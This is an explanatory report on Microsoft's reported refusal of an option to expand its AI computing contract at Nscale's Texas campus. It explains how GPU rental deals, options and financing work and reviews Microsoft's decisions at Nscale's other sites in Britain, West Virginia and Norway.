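# Microsoft's refusal of a larger AI computing deal with Nscale

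## Who are Microsoft and Nscale, and how is AI computing power rented?

Microsoft is an American software company that also runs Azure, one of the world's largest cloud-computing services. Nscale is a young London company that builds data centres, fills them with AI chips and rents the computing power to large customers, including Microsoft. On 5 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had turned down an option to rent more computing power at an Nscale site in Texas. The option would have more than doubled Microsoft's existing contract there, according to Reuters' *Microsoft rejects multibillion-dollar AI deal with UK’s Nscale, FT reports* (2026).

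A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Microsoft turned down the larger deal months before Nscale filed in September 2026 to sell shares in New York, and that the existing Texas agreement stands (EconoTimes, *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports*, 2026). By the time the story came out, Microsoft had also withdrawn from Nscale's planned data centre in Britain and had just sold $25 billion of bonds, so the refusal had several possible explanations.

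AI computing customers rent GPUs, the chips (mostly Nvidia's) that train and run AI models. Electricity limits how many GPUs a building can hold, so the industry measures a data centre's size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. In Texas, Nscale planned about 240 MW for about 104,000 GPUs. That is about 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling and other equipment, or roughly what an electric kettle uses.

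### Why Microsoft rents

Microsoft is a hyperscaler, one of the few very large cloud companies, like Amazon and Google. It builds its own data centres and also rents from neoclouds, newer and smaller companies that rent out GPU capacity, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN and Nscale. According to Lockwood, whose website has a file on CoreWeave, Microsoft's payments to CoreWeave rose from $81 million in 2023 to $1.2 billion in 2024, when they made up 62% of CoreWeave's revenue.

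Microsoft rents from neoclouds partly to save time. A conventional data centre takes 24 to 36 months to build, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*, and a neocloud that already holds a site with power can have chips running sooner. GPUs are also scarce, and when Microsoft signed with Nebius in September 2025, Visible Alpha (2025) read the deal as a way to spread its access to them over more suppliers than CoreWeave. Renting also lets Microsoft pay over several years while the neocloud raises the capital for the chips. Microsoft explained its Nscale deal in vaguer terms. In the announcement by Nscale (2025), Jon Tinter, Microsoft's president of business development and ventures, spoke of making products "available globally with sustainability and scalability in mind".

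### How one rental deal works

Nscale's campus near Barstow, in Ward County, Texas, shows the order of events. Other neoclouds have disclosed more than Nscale about their contracts with Microsoft. Their filings supply some of the missing details, though Nscale's terms may differ.

To supply computing power, Nscale first needs land and electricity. In Barstow it leased an existing campus, Cedarvale, with all of its 234 MW, from the bitcoin-mining company Ionic Digital. The lease runs for ten years at a total rent of about $2 billion, according to *Ionic Digital $2 billion lease agreement for hyperscale data center with Nscale*, a notice from Ionic's lawyers, Davis Polk. It is a "triple net" lease, so Nscale also pays the property's taxes, insurance and upkeep. A bitcoin mine is a suitable site because it also needs a large grid connection, which is slow to get. At a site in West Virginia,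 Nscale plans instead to generate its own power with roughly 1,000 gas-fired Caterpillar generators, because the standard equipment has waiting lists of years, The Information reported in March 2026.

Nscale announced its Microsoft contract on 15 October 2025, the same day Ionic announced the ten-year lease, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Wins $14B Microsoft AI Deal* (2025). The contract gave Nscale a tenant of its own, without which a ten-year lease would be a heavy commitment.

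The neocloud then uses the signed contract to help it borrow. When Nebius announced its contract with Microsoft, it planned to pay for the equipment partly from the contract's cash flow and partly with debt secured against the contract, on terms that Microsoft's credit quality would improve. Nscale got its loan for Barstow on 31 August 2026, when the quarter in which it had promised its first deliveries had already begun. It can borrow up to $1.85 billion through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that keeps the project's debt apart from the rest of the business (Nscale, 2026). The loan has an investment-grade rating, which Nscale would probably have struggled to earn on its own. It had a net loss of $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its share filing, as cited in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). The loan is a delayed-draw loan, which means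 that Nscale draws the money as hardware is installed rather than all at once, as City AM explains in an article about an earlier Nscale loan, *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit*.

The chips cost far more than the site. IREN has a five-year contract with Microsoft worth about $9.7 billion, for about 200 MW of computers at Childress, Texas. Alongside it, IREN agreed to buy $5.8 billion of GPUs and related equipment from Dell, as TechInformed reported from the company's filing. That is $29 million per megawatt, and 60% of what Microsoft is due to pay. The Information's rule of thumb is higher, upward of $50 billion per gigawatt ($50 million per megawatt). Nscale's Barstow loan supports equipment that draws about 275 MW. Nscale did not explain why this is more than the 234 MW in the lease. At those two rates the equipment would cost between about $8 billion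 and $14 billion, so the loan covers at most a quarter of it. The rest has to come from shareholders, other lenders or the customer.

Service starts in batches, or tranches, and the neocloud can lose the sale if a batch is late. Microsoft may terminate that part of the service if Nebius misses a delivery date, overruns a grace period and cannot offer other capacity, according to the copy of Nebius's filing at Equibles.

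Customers make most payments after delivery, but some in advance. According to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026), Microsoft committed $7 billion upfront to Nebius on condition that Nebius deploys the GPUs and keeps them available, and Microsoft can claim service credits if they are down too often. Microsoft also pays IREN 20% of each tranche in advance, which IREN credits back after the 24th month of service. These prepayments total about $1.9 billion over the whole contract, a third of IREN's bill from Dell. A customer that prepays this much is in effect lending its supplier part of the price of the chips.

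### Which documents bind whom

Announcements in this business tend to run several kinds of paper together under the word "deal". They create quite different duties.

| Document | What it is | Customer's duty | Supplier's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay contract | A contract for capacity at a set price over a set term | To pay for capacity made available, whether or not it uses it | To make the capacity available |
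| Statement of work | A binding order under a general agreement, with the site, capacity, dates and price | To pay as ordered | To deliver as ordered |
| Option | A right for the customer to take more capacity on agreed terms before a deadline | None, unless it exercises the option | To keep the capacity on offer |
| Letter of intent | A statement that two parties plan to contract | Usually none | Usually none |

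The two companies first sign a general agreement, often called a "master services agreement", which sets the standing terms. They then add orders, or statements of work, as sites come up, and these can be take-or-pay. CoreWeave signed a master services agreement with Microsoft in February 2023. CoreWeave says in its prospectus that the vast majority of its revenue comes from multi-year take-or-pay contracts, as opposed to on-demand sales, where customers pay as they go. Late delivery matters so much because even a take-or-pay customer owes nothing for capacity that does not exist yet.

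In March 2026, Nscale announced a letter of intent with Microsoft for up to 1.35 GW in West Virginia, more than five times the first phase in Texas (Nscale, 2026). Such a letter may bind the parties on side matters such as confidentiality, but it normally leaves both free to abandon the main deal.

An option commits the supplier but not the customer, as a hypothetical contract shows. Suppose a customer signs a five-year take-or-pay contract for 100 MW at $10 million per megawatt a year, which is close to what Microsoft pays IREN. The supplier will receive $1 billion a year, or $5 billion in all, provided it delivers. The contract also lets the customer take another 300 MW at the same price if it gives notice within twelve months. If the market price rises to $12 million, the customer can exercise the option and save $600 million a year. If the price falls to $8 million, it can let the option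 lapse and rent elsewhere. The customer may have paid a fee for the option or a slightly higher price on the first 100 MW, but either is small compared with the $15 billion it would have owed on a firm order for the extra 300 MW.

If the market rises, the supplier must sell below the going rate, and if it falls, the supplier is left with plans for 300 MW and no tenant. During the twelve-month wait, it cannot promise that capacity to anyone else. It could truthfully announce a deal worth "up to $20 billion", but a bank that lends only against firm orders would count $5 billion.

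Suppliers still have reasons to grant options. An option can help win the first order, and it gives investors some reason to believe in a second phase. Lenders sometimes take unsigned business into account too. The $1.4 billion GPU-backed loan that Nscale (2026) signed in February 2026 pays for equipment for customers "with executed contracts" but also leaves some money for projects still in the pipeline. A supplier with enough leverage can get the reverse of an option, an agreement that makes the buyer carry the risk of weak demand. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reports that Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use through 2032, under an agreement valued at $6.3 billion.

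### Where Nscale came from

Nscale grew out of cryptocurrency mining. Its founder and chief executive, Josh Payne, once worked in coal mining and later helped to found Arkon Energy, a crypto-mining company in Melbourne, according to Dina's *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog* (2026). Nscale spun out of Arkon in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nscale inks 200,000-GPU data center contract with Microsoft* (2025), and has used its present name since May 2024. The two companies were still linked after the split. The Information wrote in March 2026 that Nscale "appears to have been independent for about six months", and two months later a reorganisation put Arkon and the Nscale group under one new parent company, according to Rijo. Nidhi Chappell, Nscale's president of AI infrastructure, used to head AI infrastructure at Microsoft, Nscale's largest early customer.

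Nscale's private funding grew quickly. It raised $155 million in an early round (Caproasia, *UK AI Infrastructure Startup Nscale Plans for IPO in 2026*), then $1.1 billion in September 2025 (Nscale, 2025). The Norwegian industrial investment company Aker led the September round, and Nvidia, Dell and Nokia took part. Aker put in $285 million of cash and land for a 9.3% stake, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). That price implies the whole company was worth about $3.1 billion. In October, investors advanced another $433 million for shares in the next round. That round closed in March 2026, when Nscale raised $2 billion from Aker, the American investment firm 8090 Industries, Nvidia and others, at a valuation of $14.6 billion (Nscale, 2026).

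The $2 billion includes the October advance, so the new money was closer to $1.6 billion. Computer Weekly seems to have counted the advance twice and included the $1.4 billion loan in its total of just over $4.9 billion in about a year.

On these figures, Nscale's value rose almost fivefold in under six months. Some of the rise may reflect the new cash and a Norwegian joint venture with Aker that Nscale absorbed in March. Computer Weekly attributed much of the valuation to the company's plans for more than 1.3 GW of data centres, many of them with capacity for Microsoft. Nvidia is both a shareholder and the chip supplier, but it has no duty to give Nscale priority when chips are short, as Dina (2026) notes in *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*.

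### The October 2025 agreement

Between those two funding rounds, on 15 October 2025, Nscale announced an expanded agreement to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at four sites. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025) counted the Texas contract as the companies' fourth in two months. Texas was to get about 104,000 chips from the third quarter of 2026 (Computer Weekly later gave 2027), Narvik in northern Norway about 52,000, Loughton near London about 23,000 from early 2027, and Sines in Portugal about 12,600 from early 2026. Of these 191,600 chips, about 75,000 were not new business, because the companies had already announced Narvik and Loughton. Nscale gave no price, but SiliconANGLE, citing CNBC and the Financial Times, put the contract at up to $24 billion, while The Energy Mag put it at up to $14 billion. Texas was the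 only site for which Nscale (2025) originally said Microsoft also had an option on a second phase, but Nscale withdrew that wording as incorrect on 5 November 2026.

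## What exactly did Microsoft turn down?

Almost all published accounts of the Texas option's terms rely on one sentence that Nscale later withdrew. In the announcement that newswires carried in October 2025, Nscale described Microsoft as "holding an option on a second phase of 700MW starting in late 2027". By that wording, Microsoft could have added 700 MW to the 240 MW it had already ordered. The extra 700 MW would be enough for about 300,000 more GPUs, at a cost of perhaps $35 billion to $40 billion. But the size is uncertain because Nscale's corrected announcement points to a smaller figure.

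### How good the sources are

The Financial Times attributed its story to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The newspaper valued the option at several tens of billions of dollars, according to *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026), an article for the Norwegian technology site Digi. Reuters' initial two-sentence report repeated the story and said the agency could not immediately verify it.

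Within hours Reuters had its own source, who confirmed the refusal and dated it to months before Nscale's September filing. According to EconoTimes' summary of the follow-up, the source also said that Nscale was discussing the unused capacity with several major customers. ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026), a Russian summary of the same follow-up, adds that the source said the refusal would not affect the $103 billion of contracts in Nscale's share filing.

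Two news organisations have therefore reported the refusal, although Reuters' source may be one of the people who spoke to the Financial Times. Information about the date and the talks with other customers comes from a single anonymous person. Everything that person said would reassure potential buyers of Nscale's shares: the news was old, the existing contract was safe and other tenants were interested. The person knew about Nscale's talks with other customers, so may well work for Nscale or advise it, though neither summary says so.

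The claim about the $103 billion holds up. Nscale's total counts signed contracts, and Microsoft's share, up to $43.8 billion, comes from statements of work. An option Microsoft never exercised would not have produced a statement of work, so Nscale had nothing to subtract from the total.

### What the companies have said on the record

Neither EconoTimes nor ServerNews includes a comment from Microsoft or Nscale. The nearest thing to a public statement came on 5 November, the day the story appeared, when Nscale corrected its year-old announcement. The corrected text does not mention a Microsoft option. Nscale now describes a campus of about 240 MW "with the potential to scale up to 700MW" and says it plans to reach 1.2 GW in Texas over time.

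A note at the foot of the page quotes the old sentence as incorrect but doesn't specify which part was wrong. The 1.2 GW target can't be the main error, because it is still in the corrected version, with the words "in Texas" added. That leaves the option and the size of the second phase as the possible main errors.

Microsoft may never have held an option in the strict sense. It might have had a looser right, such as the first chance to bid for new capacity, or the two companies might still have been negotiating. Microsoft could then have turned down an offer without holding a binding right to the capacity. Alternatively, the option may have been real, but the sentence on Nscale's website misstated its size or timing. Or Microsoft may have declined a real option, and Nscale wanted the sentence removed while it was selling shares because investors can sue a company that misleads them in a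 share sale. In that case, the sentence was correct when Nscale published it and had only gone out of date.

The timing doesn't help Nscale's credibility. The company left the sentence up for more than a year, and trade outlets repeated it, including National Technology News in *Nscale strikes multi-billion Microsoft deal for Nvidia AI chips*. If Reuters' source has the date right, the sentence stayed up for months after Microsoft had said no.

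Nscale's original wording, the Financial Times's sources and Reuters' source all describe an option. Most likely, Microsoft did have some right to more capacity in Texas and the sentence misstated the details. Without seeing the contract, nobody outside the two companies can tell how firm that right was, what price it set or when it expired.

### When Microsoft decided

Nscale filed publicly on 18 September 2026, according to Rijo. "Months before" that date should mean July at the latest. The earliest likely date is October 2025, when Nscale announced the option.

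The option's timetable suggests that Microsoft answered towards the end of that period. Nscale promised its first deliveries in Texas nine to eleven months after it announced the contract, at a site that already had power. A much larger second phase would have taken longer. To have it running in late 2027, Nscale would have needed to order chips and electrical equipment by about mid-2026, and probably earlier. A customer normally has to decide whether to use an option before the supplier has to commit that kind of money. So a decision in the first half of 2026 is plausible, even though only one person has given a date. Microsoft may simply have let the deadline pass.

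Nscale was already preparing its share sale by then. Rijo reports that the company submitted a confidential draft of its filing on 17 February and amended drafts in May, June and August. If Microsoft declined in the spring or early summer, Nscale and its banks had time to take the refusal into account before the public saw the prospectus.

Microsoft turned down the Texas option but kept doing business with Nscale during those months. The two companies announced their letter of intent for West Virginia in March, and Microsoft signed orders with Nscale as late as April 2026. Citing a person familiar with the matter, Capelouto (2026) reports in *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* that at some point before late August, Microsoft was in talks to rent capacity in West Virginia that eventually went to the AI company Anthropic.

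Microsoft's two decisions became public in reverse order. Its exit from the British site became known in October and its Texas refusal in November, so Seglsten's headline refers to Microsoft dropping "yet another" Nscale contract. According to Reuters' source, the Texas refusal came first, by about three months or more, and well before the bond sale at the end of October.

### The part that Microsoft kept

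Microsoft's existing contract covers the first phase of the campus, the 104,000 GB300 chips planned for Cedarvale. The site's owner, Ionic Digital, intended to move much of its bitcoin-mining fleet from there to Midland, Texas, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Wins $14B Microsoft AI Deal, Secures Texas Site*.

GB300 chips can't simply replace the mining machines, because many bitcoin mines use only fans for cooling and racks of these chips give off too much heat for that. Nscale's design pipes liquid directly to the chips in a closed loop, and heat exchangers on the racks' rear doors cool the air as it leaves.

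Published dates for the first phase vary a good deal:

| Source | Date given for the first phase |
|---|---|
| Nscale, October 2025 | Phased service from the third quarter of 2026 |
| Bloomberg, October 2025 | Opening in the third quarter of 2026 |
| The Energy Mag, October 2025 | Chips installed over 12 to 18 months, so by October 2026 to April 2027 |
| The Next Web, March 2026 | Already operational |
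| Baxtel, undated | 2027 |

Most of these dates are compatible. Bloomberg's date, taken from Nscale's statement, is for the start of service, while The Energy Mag gave the time needed to install all the chips. A campus that opens in stages from the third quarter of 2026 could well be complete in 2027, the year given in *Nscale*, an entry in Baxtel's data centre directory.

The exception is The Next Web (2026), which listed Texas among Nscale's operational sites in March. But the same list includes Loughton, the British site, where Nscale did not plan to supply Microsoft until 2027 and power is now not expected until the 2030s. The list more likely shows where Nscale had projects than where it had chips running. Nscale may have controlled a working bitcoin site in Texas by March, but that would not mean it was providing AI service to Microsoft.

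Better evidence comes from Nscale's filing, which, according to EconoTimes, showed that only $2.6 billion of its $103.4 billion of contracts was "active" on 31 August 2026, meaning that it came from capacity already in service. The first phase in Texas is worth roughly $12 billion by the estimate below. Even if all the active contracts were for Texas, no more than about a fifth of the first phase could have been running, and Nscale was also operating in Norway. So the first phase was not in full service at the end of August. Some of it may have started since, but EconoTimes still called the campus "planned" on 5 November.

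If the reported date is right, Microsoft turned down the second phase before Nscale was due to deliver any of the first, so Microsoft had no record of Nscale's service in Texas to judge.

### The loan for the first phase

The loan of up to $1.85 billion that Nscale closed on 31 August also suggests that much of the equipment was still to come. Nscale announced that the money "will fund" the installation of GB300 systems and of VR200 systems, which use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. The October 2025 plan for Texas had mentioned only the GB300.

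The loan supports equipment with an "IT load" of 275 MW, which counts only the electricity that reaches the computers. Cooling and other losses require additional power, so Ionic's 234 MW lease falls short by more than the 41 MW difference. Either Nscale has found more power at or near Cedarvale, or it expects to.

J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs arranged the Texas loan alongside one of up to $1.2 billion for a much smaller site in Madison, North Carolina. Madison has up to 40 MW, so its loan comes to about $30 million per megawatt, compared with less than $7 million per megawatt of IT load in Texas. The comparison is rough because the Madison loan also pays for refitting the site, but it fits the estimate that the Texas loan covers at most a quarter of the equipment.

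If Microsoft had already declined the option months earlier, then the second phase had lost its expected tenant before the Texas loan closed. The lenders were presumably relying on the first-phase contract, which the refusal did not change.

### How large the second phase would have been

If each GPU used about 2.3 kilowatts, as in the first phase, 700 MW would power about 303,000 GPUs. That is about 1.6 times the 191,600 that Nscale promised Microsoft across all four sites in October 2025.

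The actual number of chips would probably have been different. Nscale was already planning to install Vera Rubin systems in the first phase, so it would have been very unlikely to fill a new building with GB300 chips in late 2027. Newer chips differ in how much power they draw and how much computing they do with it, so 303,000 is best read as a measure of size in 2025 chips.

Nscale also didn't have 700 MW to offer in October 2025, at least not under the lease it announced, because the first phase would use all of Cedarvale's power. A second phase needed a bigger grid connection, generators on the site or more land with power nearby, and Nscale did not say which it planned. Microsoft therefore turned down a place in a future project. The "unused" Texas capacity that Nscale is now discussing with other customers is probably still mostly a plan.

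The reported size is also puzzling. The Financial Times wrote that the option would have "more than doubled" Microsoft's contract. Adding 700 MW to the original 240 MW would almost quadruple it, to 940 MW. "More than doubled" is still true, but it would be a strange way to describe that increase.

Nscale's correction offers a way out. If the campus can grow *to* 700 MW, instead of *by* 700 MW, the second phase shrinks to about 460 MW and the whole campus would be 2.9 times the size of the first phase. Measured against the 275 MW in the loan announcement, 700 MW is about two and a half times as much, which is closer still to "more than double". (That comparison may mix two measures, since the 275 MW leaves out cooling.)

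The Financial Times may also have been comparing payments instead of megawatts, or its sources may have described an option on only part of the second phase. EconoTimes calls the refused capacity a 700 MW addition and attributes this to Reuters, but it also cites the October 2025 announcement for the same figure, so this may not be independent confirmation. The option was announced as 700 MW, but about 460 MW better fits both the correction and the Financial Times's wording.

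### What it would have been worth

Neither company has published a price for the first phase or the option. The $14 billion figure that many outlets gave for the October 2025 deal was the Financial Times's own estimate, based on the price per GPU in comparable contracts, as National Technology News explained at the time.

The $14 billion estimate was probably based on a comparison with Nscale's Norwegian contract, which the news site Parameter reports is worth $6.2 billion for 52,000 GPUs, or about $119,000 each. At that price, the 116,600 GPUs for Texas and Portugal would cost $13.9 billion. All 200,000 GPUs would cost $23.8 billion, which is close to SiliconANGLE's figure of up to $24 billion for the whole agreement. The two totals look like the same estimate per GPU applied to different numbers of chips. Parameter gives $14 billion as the total for all 200,000 GPUs, which is probably a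 mistake because it would make each one about 40% cheaper than in Norway.

So the $14 billion most likely includes Portugal, and Texas alone comes to about $12.4 billion. Dividing that by 240 MW gives a price per megawatt, which the table below applies to both possible sizes of the second phase. The table also includes three other prices for comparison: the full $14 billion treated as all for Texas, Microsoft's contract with IREN at Childress, and Anthropic's contract with Nscale in West Virginia, which Capelouto puts at $45 billion for 460 MW.

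| Price used | Per MW | For 700 MW more | For 460 MW more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian price per GPU | $52 million | $36 billion | $24 billion |
| All $14 billion assigned to Texas | $58 million | $41 billion | $27 billion |
| Microsoft's contract with IREN | $49 million | $34 billion | $22 billion |
| Anthropic's contract with Nscale | $98 million | $68 billion | $45 billion |

Every figure in the table fits the Financial Times's "tens of billions", but this is a weak test because the phrase could mean anything from $20 billion to $90 billion. The first three prices are probably the best guide to what the two companies had in mind when Nscale announced the option, since they are close together and all come from late 2025 contracts for the same generation of chip.

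Anthropic's price per megawatt is almost twice as high, but the rent for a given chip had not necessarily doubled by August 2026. These prices are totals over the life of each contract, so a longer term raises the price per megawatt even if the yearly rent stays the same. Newer, more expensive chips would raise it too. The second phase in Texas would also have used newer chips, so its price might have been between the two, depending on whether the option fixed a price in advance or left it for later negotiation.

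All of these sums are payments from Microsoft over several years, before any of Nscale's costs.

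## Which other Nscale sites has Microsoft left, and which has it kept?

Besides declining the Texas option, Microsoft gave up capacity at two other Nscale sites in 2026. It ended a signed contract at Loughton, near London, and dropped a much larger, non-binding plan in West Virginia, where the AI company Anthropic then rented the first building. Microsoft also took more capacity at Narvik in Norway that year and kept its contracts in Portugal and Texas.

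### Loughton, Essex

Nscale wants to turn an old scaffolding warehouse in Loughton into a data centre. In September 2025, Nscale and Microsoft announced that the site would hold Britain's largest AI supercomputer. A month later, Nscale (2025) said the 50 MW building, which could grow to 90 MW, would house about 23,000 GB300 chips from the first quarter of 2027, and that Microsoft would use them for Azure. Nscale pledged £2 billion to build and open the site. Microsoft earmarked part of its promised $30 billion investment in Britain between 2025 and 2028 for the site, according to Ingham (2026) in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*.

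The British government promoted the Loughton project from the start. On 16 September 2025 it named Nscale in two press releases, one about Loughton and one about Nscale's work with OpenAI, Computer Weekly reported. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called Loughton the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026), an AFP story. "Sovereign" usually means that a country controls the computing it relies on. Loughton would have been in Britain and run by a British company, but its only announced customer was American.

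The site needed a 90 MW grid connection, and the expected date for it kept changing. Nscale at first expected power by the end of 2026, but in March 2026 it was planning to open in early 2027. Eastern Eye's *Microsoft-backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands* attributed the delay to waiting for Nvidia's latest chips. By then, Loughton Town Council was asking Nscale for proof that the project would not strain the local grid or raise residents' bills.

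*Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) reported that the problem in July became electricity, because the grid connection would not be ready for the 2027 opening, and that Nscale was discussing fuel cells with the Californian company Bloom Energy. Fuel cells can generate power on site, usually from natural gas, without waiting for the grid. By October, grid officials had told Nscale to expect no grid supply until the 2030s.

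The Telegraph reported on 18 October that Microsoft had recently terminated its agreement for the site. The newspaper gave no reason, according to the Reuters story *Microsoft pulls out of UK data center deal with Nscale, Telegraph reports* (2026), published in The Express Tribune. Microsoft confirmed its exit to AFP the next day. A spokesperson said that "this decision relates to a single site" and that Microsoft was still committed to the partnership.

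The power delay would be reason enough for Microsoft to leave, though it did not publicly blame the grid. Microsoft had ordered chips for early 2027, and Nscale had no firm way to run them for years after that. Neither company has said whether the contract allowed Microsoft to leave or whether either side paid the other. Pratty notes that data centre builders sometimes have to compensate customers for late delivery, although Nscale's delivery date had not yet arrived when Microsoft left.

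Nscale replied that it remained committed to Loughton and was looking at other power sources and other British sites. A spokesperson said the company's relationship with Microsoft was "strong and long-term" and that "this unfortunate London-wide grid issue has no impact on our other contracts".

That was probably true, as was Microsoft's remark about a single site. But if the anonymous sources have their dates right, Microsoft had by then already declined the Texas option and left the talks over West Virginia. Neither decision involved London's grid or ended a firm order, so both statements could be accurate and still leave investors unaware that Microsoft had turned down two other Nscale sites.

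### How minor was the Loughton contract?

The chief executive of Aker, one of Nscale's largest shareholders, called Loughton a "minor contract" while trying to reassure investors before the share sale, according to Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026). Tech.eu published the remark on 4 November, the day before the Financial Times reported the Texas refusal, so it does not show how Aker viewed Texas. A person familiar with the matter also told AFP that Loughton was only a small part of Microsoft's agreements with Nscale.

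The numbers support them. Loughton had 12% of the 191,600 chips in the October 2025 plan. At the Norwegian price of about $119,000 per chip, it would have brought in about $2.7 billion, or 6% of the $43.8 billion that Nscale's September filing gives for Microsoft's contracts. (The filing came out before the exit became public, so that total may still include Loughton.)

Losing Microsoft is much more serious for the site itself. Microsoft was its only publicly announced customer, according to *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026). Nscale now has to find both a tenant and a source of power. Lenders will hesitate to pay for fuel cells until the site has a customer, and the lack of power will make customers hesitate to sign.

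### What the exit does to Britain's plans

The British government does not seem to have responded publicly to Microsoft's exit. Reuters published a statement from Nscale and reported that Microsoft declined to comment, but its story includes nothing from ministers.

On 29 July 2026 Ofgem, the energy regulator, proposed measures to clear speculative data centres out of the queue for grid connections. Ingham reports that contracted demand rose from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025, and that data centres made up at least 80 GW of it. Ofgem wants large data centres to pay a commitment fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. They would get it back once connected, but lose it if they left the queue early.

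For a 90 MW connection like Loughton's, the fee would be between £21 million and £64 million, or about 1% to 3% of the project's £2 billion cost. A well-financed developer could afford that, but it might deter a developer with no tenant, which is the fee's purpose. Ofgem also proposed strict new milestones for projects in the queue, and the law firm Slaughter and May expects an "outright cull" as a result (*Pay to Stay*, 2026).

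Loughton might connect sooner if projects ahead of it drop out of the queue. That would not help much if the local network first needs new cables and substations, and Nscale's description of a "London-wide" problem suggests that it may. Other British developers are considering gas generation for more than 100 projects instead of waiting, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*.

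Loughton was also the second of the two projects from September 2025 to lose its main customer. The first was Stargate UK, a plan by OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia to install up to 8,000 GPUs initially. OpenAI paused it in April 2026, citing high energy costs and British regulation, according to Quartz (2026). Together, the first stages of the two projects would have given Britain about 31,000 GPUs.

Google may replace some of that demand. According to 李's article *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Google plans to take OpenAI's place in the British project. The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity* reports instead that Google is taking Nscale's data centre in London. Pratty places the project that OpenAI suspended in Northumberland, in the far north of England, so the two articles may describe different sites.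 Neither gives the amount of capacity Google would take.

For Britain, the grid delay matters more than Microsoft's departure. Even if Microsoft had stayed, the 23,000 chips at Loughton could not have run on grid power before the 2030s. Microsoft could still spend the money elsewhere in the country. By the estimate above, Loughton would have used about a tenth of Microsoft's $30 billion pledge, and the company's comments to AFP were about the site and the partnership, not the pledge.

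Microsoft's refusal of the second phase in Texas does not reduce computing capacity in Britain. The chips and power for that phase would have been in Texas, under a separate agreement, and Nscale never presented it as part of its British plans.

### Mason County, West Virginia

The largest plan Microsoft dropped was for the Monarch Compute Campus, a site of up to 2,250 acres near Point Pleasant. On 17 March 2026, Nscale announced that it was buying the site's owner and had signed a letter of intent with Microsoft for up to 1.35 GW, about 27 times the capacity of the Loughton building.

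Nscale planned to install Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in several batches from late 2027. The campus's own gas generators were to reach 2 GW by the first half of 2028. Under the letter, Microsoft would buy computing services for an initial period of several years and take a long-term lease on the data centre. It might therefore have been paying for the buildings long after the first chips were out of date.

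Capelouto reported that Microsoft withdrew over the summer, while reviewing its data centre portfolio and how much of its power to generate on site. Google also discussed the capacity but did not sign, after an internal review of its computing needs and capital spending. All of this comes from one anonymous person, and Microsoft declined to comment.

On 26 August Anthropic agreed to rent the first of three planned buildings. The deal runs for six years, according to *Mason County Data Center Reportedly Nets Muli-Billion Dollar Client* (Schulz, 2026). If the other two buildings match the first one's 460 MW, the three will total 1.38 GW, close to the 1.35 GW in Microsoft's letter. Microsoft had probably been considering all three, and Anthropic has taken about a third of that capacity.

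It is less clear what happened to the rest. Nscale does not appear to have announced that the letter of intent has ended. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* still mentioned the letter after Anthropic had signed, as did *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026) in October. Capelouto's source was describing talks over the lease that went to Anthropic. Microsoft could in principle come back for one of the other buildings, but it left after reviewing its whole portfolio, so it probably did not leave because of one building.

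*Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that in September workers at the campus were about to finish preparing the ground and start putting up buildings. Nscale hopes to have the first building running in 2027. Anthropic's contract is much firmer than Microsoft's letter was, but Anthropic may be able to terminate it if Nscale misses certain milestones or cannot keep the computing power available. Nscale has not yet secured the financing.

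### Narvik, Norway

Microsoft took over capacity at Narvik, in Norway, that another customer had failed to sign for. Nscale, Aker and OpenAI had launched the site in July 2025 as Stargate Norway, with a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. Two months later, Microsoft signed the first large contract there, a $6.2 billion deal for about 52,000 GB300 chips.

OpenAI wanted about half of the 230 MW campus and had called itself the "initial offtaker" (the first customer to commit to buying capacity). According to CNBC's source, cited by Quartz, it never agreed final terms with Nscale. On 14 April 2026, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips at Narvik in 2027. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) confirms that these are in addition to the $6.2 billion contract.

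Microsoft now seems to have all 230 MW. At the 2.3 kilowatts per chip planned for Texas, its first 52,000 chips would need about 120 MW. That leaves about 110 MW for the Rubin chips, or up to 3.7 kilowatts each, which is plausible for a newer and more powerful chip. The 110 MW also matches the half of the campus that OpenAI had wanted.

OpenAI withdrew from Narvik only as a direct customer of Nscale. It still plans to rent computing power there from Microsoft, which lets it use some of the $250 billion it had already committed to spend on Azure. Some of the demand behind the Narvik expansion is therefore OpenAI's, which makes the expansion weaker evidence of Microsoft's own demand for chips. But Microsoft took on the contract with Nscale, so it bears the risk that OpenAI will need less computing power than planned.

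Four commercial banks and Eksfin, Norway's export credit agency, have also committed $790 million in debt financing for the project, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026).

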